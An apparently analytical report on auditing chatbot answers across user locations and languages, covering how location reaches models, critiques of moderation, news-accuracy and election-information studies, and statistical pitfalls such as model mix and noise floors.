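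The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The search engines left a story unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries. Google objected that many of the "failed" summaries contained useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

The rules for chatbots and search pages have the same aim, but a search page can pass while leaving more work to the reader. A page with nine false articles and one fact-check passes, although many people would never click on the fact-check. NPR describes a comparable answer from Meta AI about a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never reported it, and added in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count such answers as debunks, but this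 one might have passed if chatbots were judged as leniently as search pages.

NPR also compared sources and found that chatbots and AI summaries mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The sites may have caused the errors, or few reliable outlets may have covered the stories that Claude got wrong.

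The test was in English and didn't compare locations. NPR mentions no repeated runs, so small differences between the products could be noise. But an auditor could apply the same rubric to answers collected in Bucharest and Warsaw, with enough runs in each city to account for noise. The auditor could then measure the effect of location in the same way for a search engine and a chatbot, as the change in how often a false story goes unchallenged.

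## How does a user's country reach a chatbot, and can it be held fixed?

A language model receives text, so a user's IP address or GPS reading can affect the answer only if another part of the chatbot acts on it. The product might write "the user is in Romania" into the hidden instructions, attach a Romanian location to a web search, or apply a filter that exists only for Romania. An auditor who asks a question from Bucharest needs to know whether the chatbot does any of these things.

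### What the companies document

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may estimate a user's country, state or city from the IP address. Before it searches, it usually rewrites the question as one or more search queries, which can include the location. If someone in San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, ChatGPT may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI may also send the general location, but not the IP address, to the outside search companies it works with.

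Users can share their device's location with ChatGPT, but this setting is off by default. ChatGPT can also get a location from its memory of earlier chats. In OpenAI's example, a vegan who once mentioned living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones in that city. A user who mentioned Bucharest last year might get answers suited to Bucharest while in Warsaw, and a new IP address wouldn't necessarily change that.

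Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (May 2026) lists the device, the IP address and any home or work address saved in the user's Google account as sources of location. Google uses location and past conversations to make answers more relevant. Its mobile apps also collect language preferences "to help you speak to Gemini". This seems to refer to speech recognition, so it is unclear whether an app set to Romanian answers a typed English question differently from one set to Polish. Google personalises Gemini from saved activity "depending on your settings and region", so personalisation may differ between regions even for users with identical settings.

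DuckDuckGo gives the clearest account of what location information goes into a chatbot's hidden instructions. Its Duck.ai service passes questions to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the date, the user's time zone and the region's units of measurement. It adds the city only if the user switches that on. Even without the city, the time zone can reveal the country. Romania and Poland, for example, are in different time zones, and the standard computer name for Romania's is "Europe/Bucharest".

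Some chatbots are also unavailable in some countries. When Lipphardt and colleagues tested eight models through APIs from twelve countries, 24 of the 96 model-country combinations were unavailable. OpenAI's models didn't answer from China, Cuba, Iran or Russia, while DeepSeek's answered from all twelve countries. The researchers could connect to the blocked services, but the companies replied that they didn't serve the country. Such blocks can distort comparisons between countries' averages. All eight models answered from Germany, but only those from DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI answered from Russia, so the two countries' averages would cover different sets of models.

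| Route | What an auditor can do | Closest control in a search audit |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Set it through the vantage point | Proxies or machines in each place |
| Device location | Set it or withhold it | False GPS coordinates |
| Account region, home and work addresses | Use matched new accounts, or log out | Identical artificial accounts |
| Interface language | Set it | Browser language |
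| Memory and past chats | Switch memory off, or use new accounts | Deleting cookies, waiting 11 minutes between queries |
| Location text in hidden instructions | Set it in the API, only observe it in the app | None |
| Location sent to web search | Set it in the API, influence it indirectly in the app | False GPS coordinates |
| Regional versions and blocks | Observe them | Comparing national versions of a search engine |

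Logging out removes several of these at once, and OpenAI lets people search the web without an account. Stanusch and colleagues did much the same in their election audit, using Dutch IP addresses and recommending a private browser window, a new conversation for each prompt and, where possible, no login. The results then apply to logged-out users, who may get a different product from subscribers.

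At the bottom of its results page, Google shows the source of the location it used, for example "Based on your places (Home)". Kliman-Silver and colleagues used the location shown there to confirm that their false coordinates had worked. A chatbot's answer normally has no such note, so auditors need another way to check.

### Why a foreign address may change nothing

An API request consists of the developer's text and some settings. The company running the model can see the IP address the request came from and may refuse requests from some countries. But it has good reason not to pass the location to the model, because API requests usually come from other companies' servers. A Romanian shop might run its chatbot on a server in Frankfurt, whose address doesn't show where the shop's customers are.

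If the company adds no location to the prompt, the model receives the same text from Bucharest as from Warsaw. Any difference between the answers is then noise, unless a filter or another part of the service responds to the IP address. The auditor would correctly find no effect of location, but the finding wouldn't apply to app users, because the app may tell the model where they are.

The API can also supply the wrong location. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" through the API, and the model couldn't name a country. When the developer made web search available without specifying a location, the model answered, without running a search, that the user was probably in the United States. When asked why, it quoted a line from its instructions: "The user is in an estimated location of United States."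 The settings returned with the answer also listed the United States as the country.

The developer concluded that OpenAI sets the user's location to the United States by default. But the post doesn't say where the developer was, so OpenAI could have taken the country from the IP address instead. A second participant who tried something similar got no explicit location. If the United States is the default, an audit that turned on web search and sent questions from Bucharest and Warsaw would have identified both users as being in the United States.

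An auditor can avoid this by setting the location. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes settings for country, city, region and time zone, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts the same four fields. The auditor can then send every request from one machine and change only the stated location, much as Kliman-Silver and colleagues did with GPS coordinates. By default, the model decides whether to search. OpenAI lets developers require a search, which removes one source of variation but makes the test less like ordinary use.

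The auditor still has to check that the setting worked, which takes several kinds of evidence:

- **The model's own answer.** The auditor asks "What country am I in?" several times under each condition, in conversations separate from the audit.
- **The technical record.** OpenAI's API returns the location setting, and both companies usually return the search queries. OpenAI can also list every page the model consulted, including those it didn't cite.
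- **Questions that ought to depend on location.** Jung and colleagues used "news near me" to test YouTube. If a chatbot gives the same local news in Bucharest and Warsaw, the location probably isn't getting through, and the absence of an effect on political questions means little.

A chatbot's own answer is the weakest evidence of whether it receives the user's country. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison described a case in which ChatGPT told a user their IP address and cited IP lookup websites. He pointed out that those sites would have received the address of OpenAI's data centre, not the user's. If the address was correct, it must have come from elsewhere, but Willison couldn't reproduce the result. An answer of "I don't know" is also inconclusive, because a filter outside the model may still depend on the user's country.

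Setting the prompt language doesn't guarantee the language of the search, and the search queries can reveal a mismatch. The second participant in the *Models are told the user is in the USA* thread asked for news in Japanese, but according to its reply, the model searched for "latest news" in English.

Lipphardt and colleagues verified that their connections came from the right countries, but they don't describe checking whether the location reached the models behind the APIs. They also put location information directly into prompts for Qwen 2.5, which they ran on their own servers, and moderation didn't change significantly. That result doesn't show what location information, if any, Google or OpenAI gave their models.

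### What location text does to an answer

A model that learns the user's country may mention it even when it is irrelevant to the request. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 requests that had nothing to do with geography, such as "Write a metaphor involving time." They repeated each request for 193 countries, each time telling the model that the user was in a different one. When told that the user was in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B wrote that time is "a tide in Kiribati".

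The researchers put the location in a short profile before the user's request, in the hidden instructions, or in both. They then counted the answers that named the country:

| Model | In a profile | In hidden instructions | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
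| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

When given no location, the models named the assigned country in at most 0.04 per cent of answers. Claude named the country about four times as often when the location was in the profile as when it was in the hidden instructions. Because the position of the text matters, an auditor who simulates location by adding "I am in Romania" to the question can't assume that the result matches what the app would produce.

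One published version of the hidden instructions also included the phrase "avoid being generic", which could have encouraged the models to use the only specific fact they had about the user.

Col and Chan emphasise that location text made Llama name the country up to 793 times as often, but only eight of the 19,300 baseline answers named it. The unrounded counts, 6,121 against eight, give a ratio of 765, and four fewer baseline cases would have doubled it. The paper also reports that Llama named the country in 1,714 answers, or 22.3 per cent, when the location was in the profile, but 1,714 is 8.9 per cent of 19,300. Either the count is wrong or the percentage is based on only about 7,700 answers.

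The researchers claim that the profile affects answers even when it names no country. When they replaced the country with "Unknown", up to 2.9 per cent of Llama's answers contained that word, which they describe as 72 times the baseline. But the baseline counts country names, and "unknown" is an ordinary word that might appear in a story anyway. A fair comparison would count how often "unknown" appeared without the profile. The profile did affect some answers, such as one about "the best vacation spots for Unknown locals", so an auditor who wants a condition without a location should leave the country field out.

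The main figures may be too low. The researchers cut each answer to 500 characters and searched for words from the country's name. Two of their three published examples mention Bishkek and Sydney, which this search would miss unless the answer also named Kyrgyzstan or Australia. It would also miss changes in tone or emphasis. The search could also produce false matches on single words such as "states" or "islands", but the low baseline suggests this was rare.

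The effect varied by region. In all five models, countries in Oceania had the highest average rate, while those in Asia had the lowest or second lowest. A comparison of Romania and Poland therefore can't show how much location matters elsewhere. Col and Chan also tried to train two of the models to ignore the location, but the rates changed only from 13.7 to 13.6 per cent for Llama and from 12.8 to 12.9 per cent for Qwen, both well within the noise.

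None of this shows that stating a location changes a model's answers about a court ruling. A metaphor about Kiribati isn't an error, and some users may like local references. But a model told that its user is in Warsaw might add a comparison with Polish courts to an answer about Romania. The auditor should decide beforehand whether to count such an addition as a difference.

### The app and the API

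Setting the location in the API is convenient, but most people use the app. Lipphardt and colleagues compared the two interfaces in October 2025, in a study whose judges disagreed a lot. They used 100 statements, 20 in each of five categories: religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and other sensitive subjects such as violence. They submitted each statement once to Gemini 2.5 Flash and once to GPT-5 through each interface, which gave 400 answers.

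One researcher collected all the answers from California within a week, on the same equipment, and cleared the browser's cookies between questions. The chatbots blocked attempts to automate the web interface, so the researchers entered the 200 web prompts by hand.

In the full results, GPT-4o, one of the judges, rated the web answer more moderated than the API answer in 18 per cent of pairs for each chatbot. It rated the API answer more moderated in 9 per cent of pairs for Gemini and 13 per cent for ChatGPT, and judged the two equally moderated in most pairs. The abstract misreports these figures as the percentages of web and API answers that were moderated.

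A sign test suits such data. It sets aside the ties and asks whether the remaining pairs favour one interface more often than a coin toss would:

| Chatbot and judge | Web more moderated | API more moderated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, people | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Gemini, GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Gemini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | below 0.001 |
| ChatGPT, people | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o | 18 | 13 | 0.47 |
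| ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 5 | below 0.001 |

GPT-4o's results are therefore compatible with no difference between the interfaces. Treating the web and API answers as separate groups leads to the same conclusion. The standard error is then about 5 percentage points, so the gaps of 9 and 5 points are 1.9 and 1.0 standard errors.

Claude's verdicts are far too lopsided to be due to chance, but they may reflect the judging method. The instructions counted an answer as more moderated if it gave much less detail *or* contained more warnings, so a short answer could qualify for lacking detail and a long one for its warnings. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, which left more room for warnings, while Gemini's web answers were shorter than its API answers. The instructions also labeled each answer, apparently with the name of the interface. Labeling an answer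 as coming from the consumer product may bias the judge toward rating it as more cautious, so a location audit should hide each answer's city from the judge.

The clearest finding is about answer length, which can be measured without a judge. Gemini's answers averaged 2,333 characters through the API and 1,746 on the web, while ChatGPT's averaged 1,389 and 2,752. Both differences are highly significant, so the interfaces produced different answers, though the study can't establish which were more restricted. One possible reason is the app's hidden instructions. Another is that the researchers put the sentence "You are an expert at responding to statements" in the system prompt in the API but at the start of the user's message on the web.

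The app and the API handle location differently, so the difference between them may not cancel out when an auditor compares Bucharest with Warsaw, as a constant difference would. The app may read the IP address and memory, while the API may receive only what the developer sends. The API can therefore show how a model responds to a stated location, but auditors need the app to measure what residents of the two cities see. Asking 100 questions five times each in both cities would mean collecting 1,000 web answers per chatbot. That is a lot to do by hand, and automating it raises legal and technical problems.

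### Ways of obtaining a vantage point

The cheapest way to appear to be in Bucharest is a commercial virtual private network (VPN), which sends the auditor's traffic through a server there. OpenAI confirms that a VPN may affect the location ChatGPT infers. But VPN companies sometimes misreport where their servers are, so Lipphardt and colleagues checked their servers' locations with IPinfo, a database that matches addresses to places. The chatbot's company might still use a different database that gives another location. Hannak and colleagues found this problem when Google treated some of their machines in Virginia as if they were in Britain.

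VPN servers typically sit in data centres, and many customers share each address, so a chatbot company can recognise the traffic and block it or handle it differently. A VPN also changes only the IP address. A phone in Warsaw that shares its GPS position will still report Warsaw, and the chatbot's memory will still contain whatever the user said about home.

Residential proxies send traffic through ordinary home connections, so it looks more like a local user's. Damião and colleagues used them for their search audit. The IP address may change between queries, so the auditor should record it for every run. Some proxy companies also use people's connections without their knowledge, which is an ethical reason to ask how a supplier obtains its connections.

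Local testers, such as people in Bucharest, don't have to fake their location. They can use the app on a local phone and see any regional version or block. But each person brings their own account, history and preferences, so with only one tester in each city, an audit couldn't separate the effect of location from differences between the testers. Using several testers in each city, all with new accounts and memory switched off, would reduce this problem.

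Auditors can also use local testers to check a cheaper method, much as Jung and colleagues checked their Cape Town proxy against a local machine. For a chatbot, a few testers in Bucharest could ask the audit's questions while the auditor asks the same questions through a VPN. The auditor could then compare how often each kind of answer appears in the two sets.

Users can also donate conversations they have already had. These show what people really ask and how memory and personal settings affect the answers, which new accounts can't reveal. But a donor in Bucharest and one in Warsaw will rarely have asked the same question, and almost nobody asks a question twice under identical conditions, so auditors can't measure how much the answers vary by chance. Robertson and colleagues' browser extension ran the researchers' searches on volunteers' own computers, and a similar tool for chatbots could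 ask everyone the same questions several times. The volunteers' histories and habits would still differ between countries, so only part of any difference in the answers would come from location.

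## What changes when the same question is asked from different countries?

Researchers have used both VPNs and local testers to compare chatbot answers between countries. The largest comparison, by Lipphardt and colleagues, collected more than 700,000 answers from twelve locations. The study queried the models through APIs, so the locations of the VPN servers may never have reached the models, and its automated judges disagreed widely about soft moderation. But it varied user location, prompt language and subject country separately, so its findings about location can be tested.

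### Twelve locations and 1,118 statements

The researchers chose 12 countries with very different levels of internet freedom, from China and Iran to Germany and the United States. They collected 1,118 statements and questions that they expected models to avoid. About half (550) were about politics, and the rest were about religion, sexuality, hate speech and other subjects such as bomb-making. Most referred to one country, but 245 were general enough to use for several countries.

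They translated the statements into 13 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese as two, and tested 15 models. Seven ran only on the researchers' own servers, where the user has no location. Another seven ran only on their makers' servers, and DeepSeek V3 ran on both. The location results therefore come from the eight models hosted by their makers, which the researchers queried through a VPN server in each country. From each location, they sent statements about every country in every language. For example, they sent statements about German politics in Zulu through the server in India.

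This design used the same languages in each location, so language can't explain an effect of location. But some of the statements imply where the user is. In one, the speaker complains that "our country has continued to deteriorate" since Liu He became a vice-premier of China. A model would probably infer that the user is Chinese, whatever the IP address.

Sending every statement from every location would have cost about ten times as much, so the researchers took a sample. For each combination of subject country and category, such as German politics, they picked ten statements by hand and used them for every model and location. They added up to ten more, chosen at random from the rest. Automated judges then labelled refusals and soft moderation, and an answer with either label counted as moderated.

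The moderation rate depended heavily on the subject, from 13 per cent for religion to 70 per cent for the miscellaneous statements, and also on the model, from 21 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 38 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lipphardt and colleagues write in the paper that location plays a "crucial role" too. But in the slides for their conference talk, they describe the impact of location as small, the impact of language as large, and the impacts of the query's content and the choice of model as the largest.

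The best-known figures from the study compare prompt languages rather than locations. The abstract reports "substantial geographic variation", citing soft moderation in 14.3 per cent of "German contexts" and 24.9 per cent of "Zulu contexts". These are the rates for prompts written in German and Zulu, averaged over all locations, so they don't show what users in Germany or South Africa get.

### Russia and the missing models

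Russia had the highest moderation rate of the 12 locations, 33.0 per cent compared with an average of 29.8 per cent. The researchers put this gap at 2.37 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points. Russia accounts for about half of the variance between locations. The other 11 typically differ from their own average by about one percentage point.

Russia's rate was significantly higher than that of every other location except Cuba and Iran. Those three are also the only places where no model from OpenAI or Google answered:

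| Location | Hosted models that answered |
|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran | DeepSeek V3 |
| Russia | DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 2 |
| China | DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| The other eight | All eight |

The mix of models can create a gap between countries even if every model ignores location. Take three invented models, one of which doesn't serve country B:

| Model | Moderation rate everywhere | Country A | Country B |
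|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | Available | Available |
| Middling | 30% | Available | Available |
| Permissive | 20% | Available | Unavailable |
| Average for the country | | 30% | 35% |

No model treats the two countries differently, but country B's average is 5 points higher.

Russia resembles country B, in that the mix of models available there could explain its moderation rate without any effect of location on the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest overall moderation rate of any model (38.4 per cent), answered in Russia, while GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.6 per cent), did not. The other two models available there were the hosted version of DeepSeek, which moderated about 30.3 per cent of its answers, and Grok 2, whose rate must be between the highest and the lowest. If all three models behaved in Russia as they did on average and contributed equally, Russia's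 rate would be between 29.8 and 35.7 per cent, depending on Grok. If Grok's rate was also about 30 per cent, the result would be 33.0 per cent, the figure the study reports.

This doesn't prove that location had no effect. Testing that would require comparing each model's answers to the same statements across locations, such as Claude in Russia with Claude in Germany. DeepSeek is the only model that allows this comparison for all 12 locations. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could run the comparison.

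Countries also differ in which models people can use. People in Russia may get more moderated answers because the most permissive models aren't available there. But that is a different finding from a chatbot changing its answer when it detects a Russian user, and it calls for a different remedy.

### German politics, asked from India

One of the study's most striking results involves a single model, so it avoids the problem of model mix. When the researchers sent Gemini 2.5 Flash statements about German politics, it moderated over 50 per cent of its answers to the server in India, about 35 per cent to the one in Germany and about 29 per cent to the one in Brazil. The researchers report a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between India and Brazil.

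That p-value depends on how much independent evidence there is. *Towards a better understanding of under-explored facets of Internet censorship* (Lipphardt, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same study, gives more detailed percentages. When asked from China, DeepSeek softly moderated 42.31 per cent of its answers about Indian politics and 41.15 per cent of those about Chinese politics. These are 110 and 107 answers out of 260, the total that 20 statements in 13 languages would give.

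The 13 translations of each statement aren't independent, because a model that avoids a statement in Portuguese will often avoid it in Turkish as well. So even if Gemini's figures also come from 260 answers per location, the evidence is closer to 20 observations than to 260. A gap of 21 points would be far too large to be chance if all 260 answers were independent, but chance is harder to rule out with about 20 observations.

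The locations may not have received the same 20 statements. In the paper's formula for the sample, the ten hand-picked statements are "shared" and the ten random ones "variable". The researchers also say that their random function made all statements come up equally often, which is only possible if they drew more than once. They don't say whether they made a new draw for each location, model or language. If they drew again for each location, up to half of the statements about German politics that Gemini received from India differed from those it received from Brazil.

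To estimate how large a gap this could cause, suppose that Gemini ignores location and always moderates the same 40 per cent of the statements about German politics. The ten shared statements then add the same amount to every location's rate. Among the ten random ones, the share that Gemini moderates has a standard deviation of about 15 points, which becomes about 8 points in the rate for all 20. Across the nine locations where Gemini 2.5 Flash was available, the largest gap between any two would average a little over 20 points. This is an extreme case, because a real model would moderate many statements only some of the time. If the statements' individual rates had a standard deviation of 30 points, the largest gap would average about 13 points.

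The German example is also one of many the researchers could have highlighted, since the study had eight hosted models and 44 combinations of subject country and category. A 21-point gap in one example is weak evidence that Gemini treats Indian users differently. The full collection contains only 56 statements about German politics, so a researcher could easily settle the question by sending all of them from both countries several times.

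The results for politics as a whole are equally hard to interpret. Across all models, political statements were moderated 38 per cent more often than average in Germany and 34 per cent more often in Brazil. But in the Gemini example, both countries have much lower rates than India. A different selection of political statements could explain why Germany and Brazil stand out from the six other locations that had all eight models, but the mix of models can't.

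The researchers asked each question only once under each condition, and acknowledge that they would ideally have asked several times. This matters less for an average over hundreds of statements, as long as both locations get the same statements. Two other features of the design are harder to correct for afterwards. Collecting the answers took about three months, and the paper doesn't describe sending each statement from all locations at the same time, so a model update could look like an effect of location. The researchers also used one VPN company for China, another for Cuba and Iran, and a third for everywhere else.

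### Where would a difference come from?

Lipphardt concludes that differences between locations probably come from filters that companies apply to particular places, and not from the models' training. He bases this on a test in which the researchers ran Qwen 2.5 on their own servers and stated the user's country in the prompts. He describes the results as "relatively stable", but the soft moderation of hate speech ranged from 51.1 to 62.2 per cent, depending on the country in the prompt. The study treats a much smaller gap, the 3 points between Russia and the average, as an effect of location. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers one category and the second covers all five, but if the 11-point range can be noise, the 3-point gap can be too.

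DeepSeek offers a better test of whether a company's service adds its own filtering, because the researchers ran the same model on DeepSeek's service and on their own servers. According to the paper's abstract and conclusion, the local copy moderated more, but the body gives soft moderation rates of 26.8 per cent for the service and 23.2 per cent for the local copy. The body is probably right, since it also reports a large difference in the same direction for statements about religion in China (41 per cent for the service and about 24 per cent for the local copy). Refusal rates hardly differed, at 3.5 per cent for the service and 4 per cent for the local copy. DeepSeek may therefore soften some answers outside the model, but this comparison can't show whether it does so more in some countries than in others.

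The hosted models all date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the rates are out of date. A new study could still easily repeat the design problems.

### Today's news in 18 countries

Some requests should get different answers in different places. In February 2026, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues, in *Using LLMs for News*, sent the prompt "Give me todays news" to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through VPN servers in 18 countries. They sent it three times a day for six days, each time in a new incognito window, and collected 972 answers.

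All three chatbots sometimes replied in the local language even though the prompt was in English. This is fairly direct evidence that the location reached the chatbots, since little else about an English prompt in a new incognito window would make them switch languages. It also shows that an auditor can't always change the location without changing the language of the answer. If a user in Seoul gets an answer in Korean, the content may differ because of the location itself or because the chatbot wrote in Korean and used Korean sources.

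BhanuSree and colleagues measured how local the news was by using software to pick out the place names in each answer. They averaged the distances between those places and the user's apparent location, then converted the result to a scale from 0 (entirely local) to 1. France scored 0.25 and Argentina 0.63. They interpret such differences as a bias towards the Global North, with users in the Southern Hemisphere getting less local news.

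However, Argentina would score higher than France on average distance even if everyone got identical answers. Suppose every user receives the same three stories, from Washington, London and Kyiv. Those cities are on average about 2,800 kilometres from Paris and 10,800 kilometres from Buenos Aires. The news would look much less local in Argentina, mainly because Argentina is far from most other countries. A fairer test would measure both the French and the Argentine answers from Buenos Aires, then check whether the Argentine answers were any closer.

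The researchers also counted how often each country appeared in the answers, which avoids this problem. The United States dominated everywhere. This result supports their interpretation better than the distances do, though the United States may simply have produced a lot of news in those six days.

The study didn't measure how much a chatbot's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated at the same time in the same country (the noise floor). It collected 18 answers for each chatbot in each country, but each at a different time, and the news changes between morning and evening. The prompt also doesn't name a country, so changing the user's location may change which country the answer is about, as it did in image searches for "covid hospital". That suits a study of local news, but the results can't show whether a chatbot would describe the same event differently in France and Argentina.

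### Raters who live in the country

Software can count place names, but noticing what an answer leaves out often takes local knowledge. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, had experts assess what eight free chatbots wrote about sensitive topics in 15 countries. When asked about Romania's health system, the chatbots mentioned low spending, staff emigration and informal payments. They largely omitted the hospital fires, infection scandals and corruption cases that dominate Romanian coverage, which a rater in another country might not have noticed.

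For each topic, one group of experts wrote or checked a short reference text. A second group then scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. The United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged above 4.10 overall, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico averaged 3.88 or just below. The researchers suggest that chatbots do better on countries with extensive English-language coverage and well-documented institutions.

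But each country had its own topics. Britain's were the National Health Service and immigration, while Indonesia's were the conflict in West Papua and former president Joko Widodo's efforts to hold on to power. Across the whole study, social policy scored 4.13 on average, and historical memory and corruption scored 3.98. Britain may have done better than Indonesia partly because a health service is easier to describe in a paragraph than a separatist conflict. Egypt also fits the explanation poorly, since it tied with Brazil for the highest factual accuracy score.

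The averages may also depend on very few scores. Dragomir and colleagues describe using hundreds of prompts per topic, but the country averages they report for neutrality, accuracy, balance and tone are all multiples of one-sixteenth, after rounding. We would expect this if each of the eight chatbots got one whole-number score on each of two topics. Britain's 4.69 for neutrality would then be 75 points over 16 scores, and Argentina's 3.75 would be 60. A British rater who was usually one point more generous than the Argentine one could account for the whole gap.

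The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger study with more uniform questions. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the answers distinguished opinion from fact. According to Search Engine Journal, the broadcasters collected the answers from the free versions of the chatbots between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They all used the same 30 core questions and could add local ones.

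The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that this was true "regardless of language or territory". This is good evidence that the problems weren't confined to one country or language, but it doesn't mean they were equally common everywhere. The differences between companies were large. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, and none of the others had them in more than 37 per cent.

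Comparing the countries would require caution because the samples are small. There were about 140 answers per broadcaster on average, and putting 30 questions to four chatbots produces 120, which left little room for repetition. With 140 independent answers per broadcaster and a rate of 45 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two broadcasters is about 6 points, so a gap of less than 12 points could easily be chance.

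Differences in how strictly journalists judged the answers could produce a larger gap. Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content* notes that 81 per cent of the answers had some kind of problem, which leaves 36 per cent with only problems the journalists considered minor. If one newsroom draws the line between minor and significant problems more strictly than another, it could report a much higher rate of significant problems for similar answers.

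### Why the causes can't be separated

The four studies hold different things constant between countries:

| Study | Questions | Language | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipphardt and colleagues | At least half the same | The same 13 everywhere | The same software |
| BhanuSree and colleagues | The same, but with no country named | English prompts, some local-language answers | The same software |
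| EBU and BBC | 30 the same, plus local ones | Different | Different journalists |
| Dragomir and colleagues | Different topics | English and local languages | Different experts |

In the last two, several things change whenever the country changes. Suppose that journalists in Romania found significant problems in 50 per cent of answers and journalists in Spain in 40 per cent, using the core questions. Then

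10 points = effect of location + effect of language + effect of the raters

The chatbots might make more mistakes in Romanian, or the Romanian journalists might be stricter. The chatbots might even have done 5 points better in Romania while the journalists graded them 15 points more strictly.

The broadcasters could separate the effects of location, language and differences between journalists. Each could ask the core questions in English as well as in its own language, and have its journalists rate both sets of answers. The journalists could also rate a sample of the English answers from other countries, without knowing where each came from. If Romanian and Spanish journalists consistently rate the same English answers differently, the difference must come from the journalists. If the same journalists rate English answers from Bucharest and Madrid differently, and the difference exceeds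 the noise floor, that suggests an effect of location. The broadcasters could then estimate the effect of language by comparing ratings of English and Romanian answers from Bucharest, if the journalists are equally strict in both languages.

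## What changes when the same question is asked in different languages?

In their 2024 election audit, Stanusch and colleagues varied the language and kept the location mostly fixed. They adapted the method from search-engine research, in particular that of the media scholar Richard Rogers, who uses a search engine's results to study which sources it favours. In their version, "prompting as research", they look for refusals instead.

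One audit tested Microsoft's Copilot with 100 questions, half about the European Parliament election and half about the American presidential election. The researchers translated the questions into nine other languages with Google Translate, had native speakers check the results, and ran every version twice. Copilot refused 93 per cent of the EU questions in English but only 23 per cent in Greek. For the American questions, the rates ranged from 96 per cent in English to 20 per cent in German. Refusal rates could vary little by language for the other two chatbots, because Gemini refused 98 per cent of election questions and ChatGPT refused almost none.

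Noise can't explain gaps of 70 points or more. Stanusch and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft lacked data for its filter in the other languages, had overlooked them or had treated them differently on purpose. Three months later, they repeated 50 of the EU questions in four languages. Copilot's refusal rate had fallen from 90 to 30 per cent in English and from 80 to 28 per cent in Polish, and was now roughly 30 per cent in all four. The gap narrowed because Copilot now answered most of the questions in every language.

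The language of a question can also affect what a chatbot finds when it searches the web, what it draws on from its training, and which country's rules it assumes the user is asking about. Newer audits have focused on search and training.

### English and Spanish answers about American elections

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is one of the clearest comparisons of chatbot answers in two languages. It comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models about voting in ten American states, in both English and Spanish. For each state, they asked 15 ordinary questions, such as whether people there can vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They set the user's location to the state in question for both languages, so only the language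 changed. They collected one answer for each combination, 2,400 in all, and analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with reference answers from official sources.

The models gave accurate and complete answers to 71 per cent of the ordinary questions in English and 55 per cent in Spanish. About 10 points of this 16-point gap came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. Outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Spanish.

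All six models did worse in Spanish, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall gap. The figures for individual models are less certain because the researchers ran each question only once. GPT-5.5 fell from 89 to 82 per cent, a difference of 11 questions out of 150, or about 1.8 standard errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 64 to 40 per cent, a much larger drop than random variation would be likely to produce.

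The leading questions showed almost no gap, with the models refuting the claims in 91 per cent of English answers and 89 per cent of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the language gap depends on the kind of question, but the scoring may also have contributed. Most of the gap on the ordinary questions came from omissions, and an answer to a leading question could count as a refutation however much it left out. The researchers did record whether answers directed the user to official sources, and 81 per cent of English answers did so, compared with 69 per cent of Spanish ones.

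The Spanish answers left out more even though they were at least as long as the English ones, and it is unclear why. According to ISD, de la Fuente suggested that the models have fewer Spanish sources to draw on. But the models cited much the same mix of government, news and other sites in both languages, so any shortage would have to be in what the pages contain.

The models may also have searched less often in Spanish. About 3 per cent of English answers to the leading questions had no links, compared with one in six Spanish answers. When answers to ordinary questions cited nothing, only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

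*The engine behind the answer* (Azzetta, 2026), an audit of questions about Iran, recorded whether each model searched the web when search was available. Gemini searched in 13 of 24 runs with English prompts (54 per cent) but only 15 of 72 with Persian prompts (21 per cent). An auditor who switches on web search in two languages therefore can't assume that both sets of answers used it.

### Same-day news in six languages

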